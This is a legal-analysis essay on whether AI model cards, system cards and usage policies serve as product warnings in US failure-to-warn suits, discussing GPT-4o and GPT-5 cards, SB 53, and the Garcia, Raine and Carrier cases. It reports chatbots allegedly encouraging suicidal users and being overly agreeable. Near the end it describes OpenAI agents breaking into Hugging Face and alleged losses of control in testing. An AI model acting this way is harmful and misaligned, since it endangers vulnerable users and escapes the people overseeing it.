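# Model cards, system cards and usage policies as legal warnings

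## What the documents contain and what the law asks of a warning

A model card is an AI developer's short, structured record of one model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A system card is a longer report on a deployed system, such as ChatGPT, that covers its safety tests, known risks and safeguards. A usage policy lists what users may not do with the system and is usually part of the terms of use they accept. Developers wrote the cards to be transparent about their systems and the policies to control how people use them. American courts have only begun to consider whether any of these documents also works as a product warning, as the label on a pill bottle does.

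Since 2024, chatbot users and their families have sued developers over deaths, injuries and psychological harm. Many of the complaints include a claim of failure to warn, which alleges that the product was defective, or its maker negligent, because an adequate warning of a danger was missing. A plaintiff can offer a published card as proof that the developer knew about the hazard, and the developer can answer that the card disclosed it publicly. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the details vary, but the main parts of the claim are much the same in most states.

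### From a two-page card to a long report

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019. Most of the nine authors worked at Google. The group objected that trained models came with almost no information about how well they performed or what uses they suited, so systematic errors came to light only after the models were in use and the people affected had spoken up. In one of their examples, commercial face recognition systems failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student. The card's stated purpose was to clarify what a model is for and to discourage its use where it is poorly suited.

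They asked for one to two pages in nine sections:

1. Model details: the developer, date, version, type and licence.
2. Intended use, including uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors that may change performance, such as the age or skin type of the people in a photograph, the camera or the lighting.
4. Metrics, with the reasons for choosing them.
5. Evaluation data.
6. Training data, as far as the developer can share it.
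7. Quantitative analyses, with results for separate groups and for combinations of groups.
8. Ethical considerations, including risks and the people who might bear them.
9. Caveats and recommendations.

The part of a model card on out-of-scope uses comes closest to a product warning. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that warning labels on food and toys inspired it, but their examples are mild. One example, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word), concerns poor performance more than danger. Their draft card for a smile detector rules out using the detector to judge emotions.

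"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists its intended readers as machine learning practitioners, model developers, software developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt the technology, individuals with some technical knowledge and, last, people whom a model affects. It says affected people could use a card to understand the model or "to pursue remedies", that is, after something had gone wrong. The original design therefore left room for a card to serve as evidence, but it offered much less to a person about to be hurt. The paper also calls it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and says a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

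A two-page model card may be enough for a smile detector, but a general-purpose chatbot has too many uses for a short list, and its behavior depends on filters, hidden instructions and interface as well as on the model. Developers therefore moved to longer reports on the whole system. OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Its August 2024 card for GPT-4o is a useful example, even though newer models have overtaken GPT-4o, because the San Francisco lawsuits described below concern that model. The card is about thirty pages long and describes how more than a hundred outside testers probed the model for failures, how often safeguards stopped it from imitating a voice without permission, and what risk level OpenAI assigned it for cyberattacks, biological threats, persuasion and autonomy. A section on effects on society covers,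 among other topics, users becoming emotionally reliant on the model. The card uses the vocabulary of safety researchers, and a reader needs some idea of what an evaluation set is to follow the results. Other developers have published longer cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has more than a hundred pages.

A usage policy adds contractual force. OpenAI's policy, for example, forbids people to use its services to promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm. A user who breaks such a rule can lose their account, and a developer facing a lawsuit may cite the breach in its defence. The policy does not have to explain why a rule exists or what the system tends to do when someone breaks it.

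### The claim, element by element

*Warning! Failure to Read this Article May Be Hazardous* (Bowbeer, Lumish and Cohen, 2000) listed failure to warn among the most common allegations in product liability suits. Courts first decide whether the maker had a duty to warn. FindLaw's *Legally Adequate Warning Labels* (2016) gives four conditions for this duty, taken from *Billiar v. Minnesota Mining*, a 1980 federal appeals decision. The product must be dangerous; the maker must know, or be in a position where it should know, of the danger; the danger must arise when people use the product in the usual and expected way; and the danger must not be obvious or well known to the user. If the duty exists, the plaintiff must then show that the warning was missing or inadequate and that this caused the harm.

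A plaintiff can usually bring the claim as negligence, which depends on whether the maker behaved as a reasonably careful maker would, or as strict liability, which depends on the product and in principle not on the maker's care. That distinction is hard to maintain for warnings, since it seems odd to call a product defective for lacking a warning about something nobody could have known. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), a shipyard worker's suit over asbestos, the California Supreme Court allowed the manufacturers to present evidence of what was scientifically knowable at the time. A maker is strictly liable in California for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was "known or knowable" in light of the best scientific and medical knowledge available when it made and distributed the product. The comparison of the two claims below draws on *Anderson* and the state's standard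 jury instructions.

| Element | Strict liability in California | Negligence in California |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The maker knew of the risk, or available science made it knowable | The maker knew of the danger, or reasonably should have known |
| Danger | Substantial danger in an intended or foreseeable use, including foreseeable misuse | The product was dangerous, or likely to be, in a foreseeable use |
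| The user's awareness | Ordinary consumers would not have recognised the risk | The maker knew or should have known that users would not realise the danger |
| Omission | The maker gave no adequate warning | The maker gave no adequate warning, and a reasonable maker would have given one |
| Causation | The missing warning was a substantial factor in the harm | The same |

In the fourth row, negligence and strict liability can produce different outcomes. Suppose a developer's tests reveal a dangerous failure that appears only in very long conversations, and the developer decides, for respectable reasons, that it is too rare to mention. Those reasons may defeat a negligence claim, but under *Anderson* the reasonableness of staying silent about a known risk is no defence to strict liability.

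Other states have largely closed this gap. Many courts look to the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers. Section 2(c), which FindLaw reproduces, treats a product as defective when "reasonable instructions or warnings" could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and their omission "renders the product not reasonably safe". The word "reasonable" brings back the negligence standard, and FindLaw describes a trend towards one reasonableness test whatever the claim is called.

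Plaintiffs suing chatbot makers allege fairly consistent dangers. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* lists false statements that the chatbot presents confidently and the emotional reliance that can follow prolonged use. When the user was a minor, plaintiffs also allege that nobody warned the parents.

### What makes a warning adequate

A manufacturer that gives an inadequate warning can be as liable as one that gives none, so much of the litigation is about whether the warning was good enough. In *Pittman v. Upjohn Co.* (1994), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted a list of criteria for judging warnings from an earlier New Mexico case. A 26-year-old man had taken his grandmother's diabetes tablets, apparently believing they were aspirin, and suffered permanent brain damage. The only warning on the bottle was to keep medicine away from children, but the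 manufacturer's package insert told doctors and pharmacists about the risk of dangerously low blood sugar and advised them to explain it to patients and responsible family members. The doctor had not done so. The manufacturer still won because the law lets makers of prescription drugs direct their warnings to the physician.

Under the court's criteria, a warning must indicate the scope of the danger and how serious the resulting harm could be. Its physical form must be able to alert a reasonably prudent person. An instruction alone may be inadequate if it doesn't state the consequences of ignoring it. The means of conveying the warning must also be adequate. Together with law from other states, these criteria can be grouped into four questions about any document a developer publishes.

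*Audience* means who receives the warning and how. Upjohn could use technical language because its warning went to the doctors who prescribed the drug, and the Tennessee Supreme Court judged the warning in light of their expertise. Someone using a chatbot on a phone has no such expert to interpret a warning for them. According to FindLaw, the duty to warn can extend to bystanders as well as users, though a maker need not warn the general public. A report on a website has roughly the opposite reach, since anyone can read it but the person at risk may never see it.

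*Conspicuousness* covers placement, timing and form. New Mexico's jury instruction, *Warning or directions; adequacy* (NMOneSource), requires a warning to take a form that can reasonably be expected to catch the foreseeable user's attention. For a chatbot, timing may matter more than type size, because some of the alleged dangers build up over weeks of conversation, long after the user clicked through the sign-up page.

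Most of the Tennessee list requires a warning to be specific about the nature of the danger, how serious it is, and what could happen if the user ignores the advice. The court also required the warning's intensity to match the risk. A statement that answers may contain errors would do poorly by these criteria if the hazard were a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user.

The Tennessee list does not include comprehension as a separate item, perhaps because the readers in that case were doctors. New Mexico requires that the foreseeable user be able to understand the warning. The Texas test, in an opinion in *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz*, requires the same for the average user.

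Whether a warning meets these standards is normally a question of fact, which in practice a jury decides. But in *Pittman*, the court found the insert clear enough to decide the point as a matter of law. To win the same way, on the text of its card alone, a developer would first have to show that the card went to the right reader.

### Statements that resemble warnings

Several kinds of statement resemble a warning but do not serve as one. An actual warning to a chatbot user might be an on-screen notice, shown during a long session, that the system tends to agree with users even when their beliefs are false or dangerous, and that people in distress have come to serious harm.

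An instruction, such as "Check important facts before relying on them", tells the user how to use the product properly. According to FindLaw, clear instructions do not necessarily satisfy the duty to warn, because the user may still not know what the danger is.

A disclaimer limits the maker's responsibility. "Answers may be inaccurate, and you rely on them at your own risk" covers reliability but not injury. Disclaimers can still carry legal weight in other kinds of cases. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation over a false statement by ChatGPT, the company pointed to its notices about unreliability, as Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of those notices, which bore on whether a reasonable reader would take the output as fact. Because the case concerned defamation, it leaves open whether the same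 notices would warn anyone of physical harm.

A prohibition, such as the ban on self-harm content in OpenAI's usage policy, tells users what they must not do. Under the Tennessee criteria, a simple directive like this is a weak warning unless it also states the consequences of not following it. A ban on self-harm content has the further problem that the person most likely to break it may be the person in danger.

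When a developer tells a regulator, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, that a model caused a serious incident, the state may act on the report, but the model's users are not told.

### A duty to publish in California

That last example comes from SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Before or when such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on its website listing the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role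 of outside evaluators. The Act expressly allows developers to include this material in a larger document, such as a system card or model card.

Complying with SB 53 does not by itself make a model card a legal warning. The Act defines catastrophic risk by events that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. A single user's mental health crisis falls outside that definition, so a developer could comply fully and publish nothing about the danger at issue in a given lawsuit. The Act requires conspicuous publication on the developer's website, but a person in the middle of a conversation is unlikely to look there.

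Complying with SB 53 might still help a developer's defense a little. Under section 4 of the Restatement, a court may consider whether a product met a safety statute that addresses the risk in question, although meeting it does not rule out a defect. SB 53 addresses a different risk from those behind most consumer injuries. The argument would be stronger if the injury came from the kind of catastrophe the Act covers, though most of the victims would probably never have used the model. A developer is also free to go beyond the statutory minimum and write about ordinary harms in plain language, but that text would have to pass the usual tests of adequacy.

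### Where the courts stood in December 2026

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, is the leading decision on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with characters on the Character.AI app. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) explains that she treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions that the characters conveyed.

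She also upheld the failure-to-warn claim. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) quotes the allegation she found sufficient: had Garcia known of the app's dangers, she would have kept her son from using it. On that theory, the parent is the person to warn. But the ruling was on a motion to dismiss, where a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. It establishes that such a claim can be stated, but little about what would prove it. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, and no jury considered what an adequate warning would have been.

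The largest group of cases is in San Francisco, where the California Superior Court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026 under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The suits arise from GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law. Microsoft was also a defendant by 4 August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

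Despite the title of the proceeding, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings. If that is right, the strict liability claims could fail, though ordinary negligence claims would remain. Earlier rulings on social media support both sides. According to the National Law Review, a California court found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal court that year examined platforms feature by feature. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

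A federal ruling of 13 April 2026 bears more directly on what a card would have to contain. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to throw out a suit by the estate of a man who had killed his mother and himself, although the mother's estate was already suing in state court. Part of his reasoning, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, was that failure to warn depends on the specific risks known to the defendants, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The judge was deciding whether one case should wait for another, so he did not decide liability. If other courts follow his reasoning, though, a general passage about mental health in a system card may not be an adequate warning for every kind of injury.

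As of 5 December 2026 no court appears to have decided whether a model card or system card is an adequate warning.

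## Whether a published disclosure proves that the developer knew

In California, both forms of the failure-to-warn claim depend on what the developer knew or could have known about a danger. A plaintiff who offers a model card or system card as proof of that knowledge relies on four premises:

1. The card is the developer's own statement.
2. It describes the hazard that caused the injury.
3. It describes the model that the injured person used.
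4. It dates from before the injury.

When all four conditions are met, a developer can hardly deny actual knowledge, meaning what it in fact knew. A card that fails one of them may still be evidence of constructive knowledge, meaning what the developer should have known given the science and testing of the time. Constructive knowledge is enough for liability, but actual knowledge matters more for punitive damages, where plaintiffs typically try to prove that the developer consciously disregarded safety.

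*Raine v. OpenAI* is a useful test because the main documents have firm dates. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco after the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. The account of his use consists of allegations from the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC wrote.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
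| 8 August 2024 | Date of the GPT-4o system card |
| September 2024 | Adam Raine begins using ChatGPT regularly |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5 system card |
| 26 August 2025 | The family sues, and OpenAI publishes a blog post about its safeguards |
| 27 October 2025 | Date of OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 card |

### The company's own words

Courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) removes that bar when a plaintiff offers a defendant's own statement against the defendant, and section 1220 of California's Evidence Code has much the same effect. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) easily qualifies, since OpenAI published it under its own name.

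Employees' remarks are harder to use. The federal rule covers what employees say about their work while still employed, and the test in California is generally whether the speaker had authority to speak for the company. The Raines quote several people who had left or were leaving OpenAI, and OpenAI can dispute whether any of them spoke for it.

The rule allows a statement to be used only against the party that made it. OpenAI could not use the rule to offer its own card as proof that its testing was thorough, and would need witnesses or internal records instead. But when a plaintiff reads out one sentence of a card, the developer can ask the court to admit whatever else the jury needs to understand it. For the GPT-4o card, that would include many qualifications.

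### Emotional reliance as a possibility

The relevant section of the GPT-4o card briefly discusses people attributing human qualities to the model and relying on it emotionally. OpenAI wrote that during early testing, some users addressed the model in language that might indicate a bond, such as "This is our last day together." The company said this appeared benign but wanted to investigate how such effects develop over longer periods. It suggested that users might come to need less human contact, which could benefit lonely people but might harm healthy relationships. It also noted that a model that stores personal details and brings them up later creates a potential for "over-reliance and dependence", and it promised further study.

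This passage satisfies three of the premises. OpenAI wrote it, about GPT-4o, the month before Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly. It is less clear that the passage describes the hazard at issue in his case. The section does not mention suicide, teenagers or people in crisis, and much of it concerns the new voice feature, whereas the family mostly quotes typed messages. The remark about stored details is more relevant, because the family alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature deepened Adam's dependence.

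The card shows that by August 2024 OpenAI had thought of emotional reliance and considered it worth studying, but not that OpenAI knew reliance was injuring anyone. It is better evidence of constructive knowledge, since a company that has raised a question and promised to study it can't easily claim that nobody would have thought to ask. The plaintiffs would need internal records to find out what OpenAI did about it over the following eight months. Published research may also help. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which cites the GPT-4o card, dates from April 2025, the month of the death. That is too late to prove much about what was knowable when Adam started using ChatGPT, though it suggests that researchers could study the subject with the methods of the time.

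The card alone also doesn't prove that OpenAI knew by the time it released GPT-4o, the date the family uses in its strict liability claim. The card appeared almost three months after the release. Outside testers worked on the model from early March to late June 2024, so OpenAI may have made its observation before or after the release. Because OpenAI keeps supplying and updating ChatGPT, the family can argue that what the company learned later also counts, at least in negligence.

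OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from a new test for emotional reliance, which checks whether the model's answers break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model passed 50.7% of the time and the October version 97.6%. The test did not exist when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran it on that version later. The results therefore cannot show what the company knew in April 2025, and they describe a different model from the one Adam used. They would be much stronger evidence for someone harmed by GPT-5 after the addendum came out.

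### A test score from after the death

The Raines rely more on the GPT-5 card. According to Edelson PC, the card reports that in the category "self-harm/instructions", GPT-4o succeeded 100% of the time when testers sent a single harmful prompt, but 73.5% of the time in tests with several rounds of conversation. The family infers that, although OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations, it had evaluated the model's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts and thereby concealed the danger.

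The hazard here is a close match, and the score is a measurement, whereas the earlier card described only a possibility. But OpenAI published the figure almost four months after Adam's death, and the publication date does not show when anyone at the company first saw a result like it.

It is also unclear which version of GPT-4o the score describes, because OpenAI updated the model several times under the same name. OpenAI explains in its later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that its scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models. If it did the same in August 2025, the 73.5% belongs to a version that Adam may never have used.

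The drop from 100% to 73.5% also may not measure the effect of a longer conversation. The lower figure appears to come from OpenAI tests called Production Benchmarks. In the October addendum, OpenAI says it deliberately built those tests around difficult cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes its offline tests as typically very long conversations that already contain bad answers from earlier models. If the August 2025 tests were similar, GPT-4o faced harder material as well as more rounds, and the effects cannot be separated using only the two figures. A jury should not take 73.5% to mean that about a quarter of real conversations about self-harm went wrong.

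The GPT-4o card also weakens the claim that OpenAI tested with isolated prompts. OpenAI describes four phases of red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave. Ten testers used single prompts in the first phase, thirty used both single prompts and longer exchanges in the second, and 65 used conversations of several rounds in each of the last two. The testers covered self-harm, among other topics. The family still has a point about the scores, because the card gives no separate result for self-harm in long conversations, and some of the testing took place after GPT-4o launched.

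This evidence of longer tests could also help the family. If testers were holding long conversations with GPT-4o in the first half of 2024, OpenAI could probably have scored its answers on self-harm in such conversations at the time. The family could argue that the weakness was knowable before Adam started using ChatGPT, even if nobody had measured it. An expert would have to show that a test like the one from 2025 was feasible in 2024 and would have produced a similar result. The 2025 score would then support constructive knowledge, though it would still be poor evidence of actual knowledge.

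The blog post of 26 August 2025 may be more useful evidence of actual knowledge than either card. As quoted by Edelson PC, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "we have learned over time" that they can be less reliable in long ones. This wording implies that the company had known for a while, but it doesn't give a date. The family alleges that OpenAI either found the flaw in testing before the launch or learned of it in the following months, some of which fall after Adam's death. Only the company's internal records are likely to settle which is right.

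### Later tests and later repairs

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 separately limits evidence of what a company did after an injury. If a later repair or safeguard would have made the injury less likely, a plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The plaintiff may use it for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs.

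California's version, section 1151 of the Evidence Code, is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a manufacturer had changed the metal in a vehicle's gearbox after an accident, and the California Supreme Court held that section 1151 did not bar evidence of the change in a strict liability case. The court doubted that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a dangerous part in place just to keep evidence of an improvement from a jury. The Raines plead both strict liability and negligence in state court, so a judge might let the jury consider a later safeguard on the strict liability claim but tell it to ignore that safeguard on the negligence claim.

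A test report usually doesn't count as a later remedial measure. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a stress test that the manufacturer had run after a crash, because remedial measures are the steps a company takes in response to what a test reveals. On that reasoning, the October 2025 update that improved ChatGPT's answers is a later remedial measure, but the 73.5% and 50.7% scores are not. OpenAI might reply that publishing the results was itself a new warning and so deserves the rule's protection. That argument would be awkward for OpenAI, because it could then be asked why users had no such warning before.

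The date of the injury can also decide whether the rule applies. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of "issues with overly agreeable responses", as quoted in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for Kristie Carrier, whose 24-year-old daughter Alice died by suicide in July 2025. The withdrawal came after the injury in the Raines' case but about two months before Alice's death, so the rule does not exclude it in Carrier's case. There, OpenAI's explanation is evidence that the company knew GPT-4o could be too agreeable. OpenAI can answer that it was describing a version it had just removed.

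### Proving knowledge without a card

Neither of the Raines' two failure-to-warn counts mentions a system card, although both incorporate the earlier paragraphs about the scores. As evidence that OpenAI knew, Edelson PC instead cites warnings from the company's safety team and outside experts, the company's moderation systems and data about users, and a remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman.

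The staff warnings have the most helpful timing for the plaintiffs. The family alleges that Altman overruled employees who wanted more time for testing before the May 2024 launch, which would put the company on notice before release. But the allegation is general, and wanting more time is different from reporting that the model encourages suicidal teenagers. The plaintiffs will have to show what the staff feared.

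The moderation data are much more specific. OpenAI's software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. OpenAI could argue that an automated score is not knowledge if no employee looked at it, and the family could answer that the company built the software to learn of such messages. Either way, the flags concern one user in the months before his death, so they are more relevant to whether OpenAI should have intervened than to what it should have told everyone who signed up.

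The Altman remark is the weakest of the three. The complaint quotes him as saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". He said this on a podcast in July 2025, after Adam's death, while discussing whether such conversations should be legally confidential, as conversations with a therapist are.

The opening of the Carrier complaint makes similar allegations without citing a card. Tech Justice Law cites safety researchers' objections, months of testing compressed into a week, OpenAI's records of Alice's messages, and Altman's public reply to the criticism that "we have a lot more to do". It also pleads that OpenAI "understood, or should have understood" that lonely or distressed users would form unhealthy attachments, which lets the plaintiffs rely on constructive knowledge if they cannot prove actual knowledge. For plaintiffs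 who have this kind of evidence, a card mostly corroborates it. The card can show that a concern had reached the people who write the company's official documents.

### Public warnings in two other lawsuits

Two complaints from November 2026, neither of them a failure-to-warn case, rely more heavily on developers' public statements about risk. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the first on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That complaint concerns the July 2026 cyberattack in which OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* pleads unfair competition (unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices) and public nuisance (harm to the community at large).

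The state alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes the attack foreseeable. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. The state does not have to prove that a better warning would have protected Hugging Face. The complaint also cites a non-public statement. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This admission is more specific than the company's general warnings, and plaintiffs in other cases will probably ask for the records behind it.

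Four public-interest groups, including Public Citizen, brought the second suit, asking the court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the companies' leaders at length. In 2015 Altman said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The groups also cite Anthropic's share-offering documents, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They accept these predictions as correct and argue that the companies should not be allowed to continue despite them.

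Most of this would prove little in a product case. Altman's 2015 remark predates every product OpenAI has sold, and a forecast about humanity does not identify a defect in a particular model. Such evidence may prove more in an unfair-competition case, where the groups are challenging the development of such systems as a whole.

### Whether this punishes candour

Developers can reasonably object that if a frank paragraph in a system card becomes a plaintiff's exhibit, their lawyers will want the next card to be vaguer. Readers would then learn less about the risks, and the companies that had volunteered the most would be the easiest to sue. Rule 407 rests on a similar worry, that people will avoid making repairs if the repairs can be used against them in court.

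A developer can still be liable for a knowable risk that it never wrote about, because constructive knowledge does not depend on publication. Plaintiffs can also demand internal test results, moderation records and emails, and the warning counts in *Raine* rely mainly on such material. Misleading reassurances are a separate source of liability, as the attorney general's complaint illustrates.

SB 53 and securities law now also require some disclosure. Securities law, for example, required Anthropic to describe its material risks before it sold shares. But disclosure about injuries like those in *Raine* and *Carrier* is still largely voluntary.

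The objection is strongest when it concerns testing, because a company that never runs a test has no bad score to hand over. The plaintiff must then pay experts to prove that the test was possible and what it would have found. OpenAI's record is mixed. It published the poor 50.7% result on emotional reliance two months after the Raines sued, so the lawsuit did not stop it from disclosing the result, but the same document also announced the improved score.

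Courts can give speculation less weight than measured failures when deciding what a developer knew. A statement that something might happen and needs study, like the one in the GPT-4o card, is weak evidence of actual knowledge. If juries treated it as proof, developers would have good reason to stop speculating in public. A measured failure is stronger evidence, because a company that has seen the result can decide whether to fix the problem or tell its users.

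## Whether the disclosure reaches the person at risk

A developer that finds a dangerous failure in testing can report it in a system card on its website. Suppose the card states plainly that the model's safeguards on self-harm weaken in long conversations. Four people might need that information: an engineer at a deployer (a business that builds a product on another company's model), an adult who uses the developer's own chatbot, a child who uses it, and a bystander who has never used it.

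The engineer is the most likely of the four to read the card, because choosing a model is part of the job and the technical vocabulary that puts off other readers is familiar. But the engineer usually isn't the person who gets hurt, so the developer has to show that it could rely on the deployer to warn its own customers.

### Relying on the deployer

The leading California decision on this is the state Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). William Webb, a warehouse worker and truck driver, handled asbestos cement pipe in the 1970s and learned in 2011 that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to the pipe's manufacturer, Johns-Manville. Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn Johns-Manville because the manufacturer already knew so much about asbestos.

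The court agreed that a supplier can sometimes rely on its customer, under a rule called the sophisticated intermediary doctrine. The supplier must prove two things:

1. It adequately warned the customer, or knew that the customer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually and reasonably relied on the customer to warn the people who would encounter the product.

The defence applies to both negligence and strict liability. It works best in cases like one the court described, in which a ski-binding manufacturer had warned a rental shop that its bindings didn't work with certain boots and explained how to recognise and treat those boots. The manufacturer had no effective way to reach individual skiers, and the shop had its own duty to warn them. By contrast, the court let the jury's verdict against Special Electric stand.

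*Webb* concerned a raw material, so a court would have to extend its holding to cover a model that receives requests from deployers' software through an API. Morrison Foerster's *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) suggested that the holding could apply to many kinds of component supplier, and an AI model that runs inside another company's app is arguably a component.

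A card could do a lot to help the developer meet the first condition, especially if the API documentation links to it. But the warning has to cover the particular hazard. In *Webb*, the court found no evidence that Johns-Manville knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other asbestos, even though it was the country's largest maker of asbestos products. A deployer may know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing that long conversations weaken their safeguards. Reassuring sales talk can also undermine a good card. At least one salesman in *Webb* had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other asbestos.

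If the card omits the hazard, the developer could argue that the deployer should have known about it. That argument is more plausible for a large hospital group with its own testing team than for two people building a companion app, though both may use the same API. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye and one colleague would have rejected it even for expert customers. She thought a supplier should have to warn its customer or know that the customer is actually aware of the danger, because including a warning with a sale costs so little.

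The second condition is harder to meet. The court found no evidence in the trial record that Special Electric had counted on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A developer could avoid that problem with a contract that requires deployers to give their users a specific warning. A general clause requiring deployers to obey the law would be much weaker evidence that the developer relied on them to warn users.

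Whether a supplier can reasonably rely on its customer to warn people depends first on how serious the danger is. According to the Supreme Court of California, the supplier of an extremely dangerous product may need to ask how its customer warns people. A developer that sells to makers of companion apps and knows of a suicide risk should probably ask them.

A court will also consider how likely the deployer is to pass the warning on. The deployer's own duty to warn helps the developer, because people may generally assume that others will obey the law. But the court recognised that a manufacturer may withhold information that makes its product less attractive. The deployer of a companion app, for example, has little commercial reason to tell customers that they may become dependent on the app. If a developer learns that a deployer isn't warning anyone, it can't ignore this.

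The remaining question is whether the supplier could have warned users directly. An asbestos broker could hardly label pipes that another company made. An API developer doesn't design the deployer's screens either, and it often doesn't know who the users are. But its model writes the replies they read, and the developer can cut off a deployer that breaks its rules. A plaintiff could argue that the developer should have trained the model to include the warning in its replies. The developer could answer that deployers need to control what they tell people through their products and can filter the model's output.

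Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on their models information about the models' capabilities and limitations. Those businesses may still not pass any of this information on to users.

*Webb* doesn't help a developer that supplies the public itself. There is no intermediary between OpenAI and a person using ChatGPT.

### Model cards in medical labelling

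A technical document can most easily serve as a warning in medicine. In *Pittman*, the Tennessee diabetes-drug case, the court allowed the manufacturer to warn the doctor instead of the patient, and California has a similar rule for prescription drugs and medical devices. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It suggests a model card as one way to organise information in a device's labelling, and includes an example. The card would describe the model's purpose, performance and known limitations to the device's users.

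A radiologist who reads such a card is trained to interpret it and decides what to do for the patient. The device also has a defined purpose, so the manufacturer can state concrete limits, such as a type of scanner it never tested the model on. The FDA reviews the proposed labelling for many devices before they go on sale. The draft also asks manufacturers to suit the labelling to its intended readers, so a card for radiologists would not be enough for a device that patients operate at home.

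The FDA published this guidance as a draft for comment, and FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers even when final. The draft also doesn't turn a general-purpose chatbot's system card into medical labelling. A patient may ask ChatGPT about a symptom without involving a clinician who has read anything about the model.

### The adult and the child

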